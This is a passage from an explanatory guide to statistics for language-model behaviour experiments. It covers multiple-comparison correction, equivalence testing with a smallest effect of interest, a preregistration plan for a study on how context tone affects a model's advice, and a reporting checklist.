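The correction must cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the write-up. Chandrahas applied this rule to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After a Holm correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and couldn't compare the models question by question, so the test was stricter than necessary.

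### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

To show that tone has little or no effect, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the true effect is smaller than some limit in both directions. The researcher has to set this limit, called the *smallest effect of interest*, before seeing the answers. The labelled steps on the bakery rubric are 25 points apart, so an average effect of 5 points is the same as one answer in five moving up a step. A researcher could reasonably decide that anything smaller is unimportant.

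At the 5% level, the test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the limits. The table shows three possible results from the design with 30 pairs and 50 questions, using limits of −5 and +5. All figures are invented.

| Estimate | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.3 to 9.7 | 3.8 to 10.2 | Tone has an effect, which may or may not exceed 5 points |
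| 1 | −1.7 to 3.7 | −2.2 to 4.2 | Any effect is smaller than 5 points |
| 3 | 0.3 to 5.7 | −0.2 to 6.2 | Undecided |

If the true effect is zero, this design has about an 84% chance of passing the test. With limits of ±3 points, the chance falls to about 15%, and raising it to 80% would take roughly 80 pairs and 130 questions. A researcher who expects no effect therefore needs to plan a larger study than one who hopes to find a large effect.

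Joshi and colleagues' interval would pass with limits as tight as ±0.5 points. Choosing those limits after seeing the interval would be circular, but the 2 to 5 points reported in earlier studies are a fair standard, and the interval is well within it.

### A plan before the first run

Lin divides this kind of research into six stages: define the goal, validate the measure, design the experiment, run it, analyse the results and report them. For the bakery study, most of the decisions belong in a plan that the researcher *preregisters* (deposits in a dated form) before collecting the final answers.

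1. State the claim and how far it should extend. "A bad concert makes this model's advice on accounting software more cautious" needs one pair and one question, while "Negative context makes models more cautious" needs many of both, and several models.
2. Finish the passages, questions, rubric and judge. Lin recommends registering the plan for developing these first and adding the plan for the experiment once they work.
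3. Estimate the four variances in a pilot, with passages and questions that won't appear in the main study. Qiu's predictions became reasonably reliable with pilots of at least 15 sources. Even then, if 15 pairs suggest a pair standard deviation of 6, the true value could easily be anywhere from 4.4 to 9.5, so it is safer to plan for a figure well above 6.
4. Set the smallest effect of interest, then choose P, Q and R. For complicated designs, Lin prefers simulation to formulas.
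5. Name the primary contrast and the correction for multiple tests. Label everything else as exploratory.
6. Write the analysis code and run it on invented data with a known effect, to check that it finds the effect and gives a sensible interval.
7. Decide when to stop. Lin allows a rule based on precision, such as continuing until the 95% interval is narrow enough. Here that means adding passage pairs and questions, since extra answers would barely narrow it. The rule must not depend on whether the result is significant.
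8. Put the prompts in random order. Companies sometimes update a model without notice, and if all the good concerts run on Monday and all the bad ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like an effect of tone.

Researchers can change the plan if something goes wrong, but they should then report the original analysis alongside the new one and explain the change.

Qiu's pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for one evaluation, so it was worthwhile only if its estimates served several studies. An estimate from one model may also be wrong for another. Planning would take far fewer model calls if researchers published the variances from their studies, but few do.

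### What to report

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item list that a panel of 80 experts voted on. The items include the number of runs but not the number of passages or questions, which matter more than runs in this kind of experiment. The list below combines the items most relevant to the bakery study with Lin's advice on grouped data.

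- The exact model version, the provider, the dates of collection and how the researcher reached the model. "ChatGPT" is not enough, because the name covers many models.
- The settings, including the temperature (which controls randomness) if the model allows users to change it, the length limit and whether any memory was on. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.
- The full text of every prompt, including system prompts, rejected passages and versions tried during development.
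- The numbers of passage pairs, questions and answers per combination, with the number of missing answers in each condition.
- The direction effect for each model in points, with its confidence interval and the method used to calculate it.
- A plot of the effect for each passage pair, and another for each question.
- The four variances, or the intraclass correlations, so that the next researcher can plan from them.
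- Every test, marked as planned or exploratory, with the correction used.
- The complete raw answers and the code, including the code that extracts scores. Other researchers can then rescore the answers even after the company has withdrawn the model.
- Funding, free computing or other links to the companies whose models are in the study.
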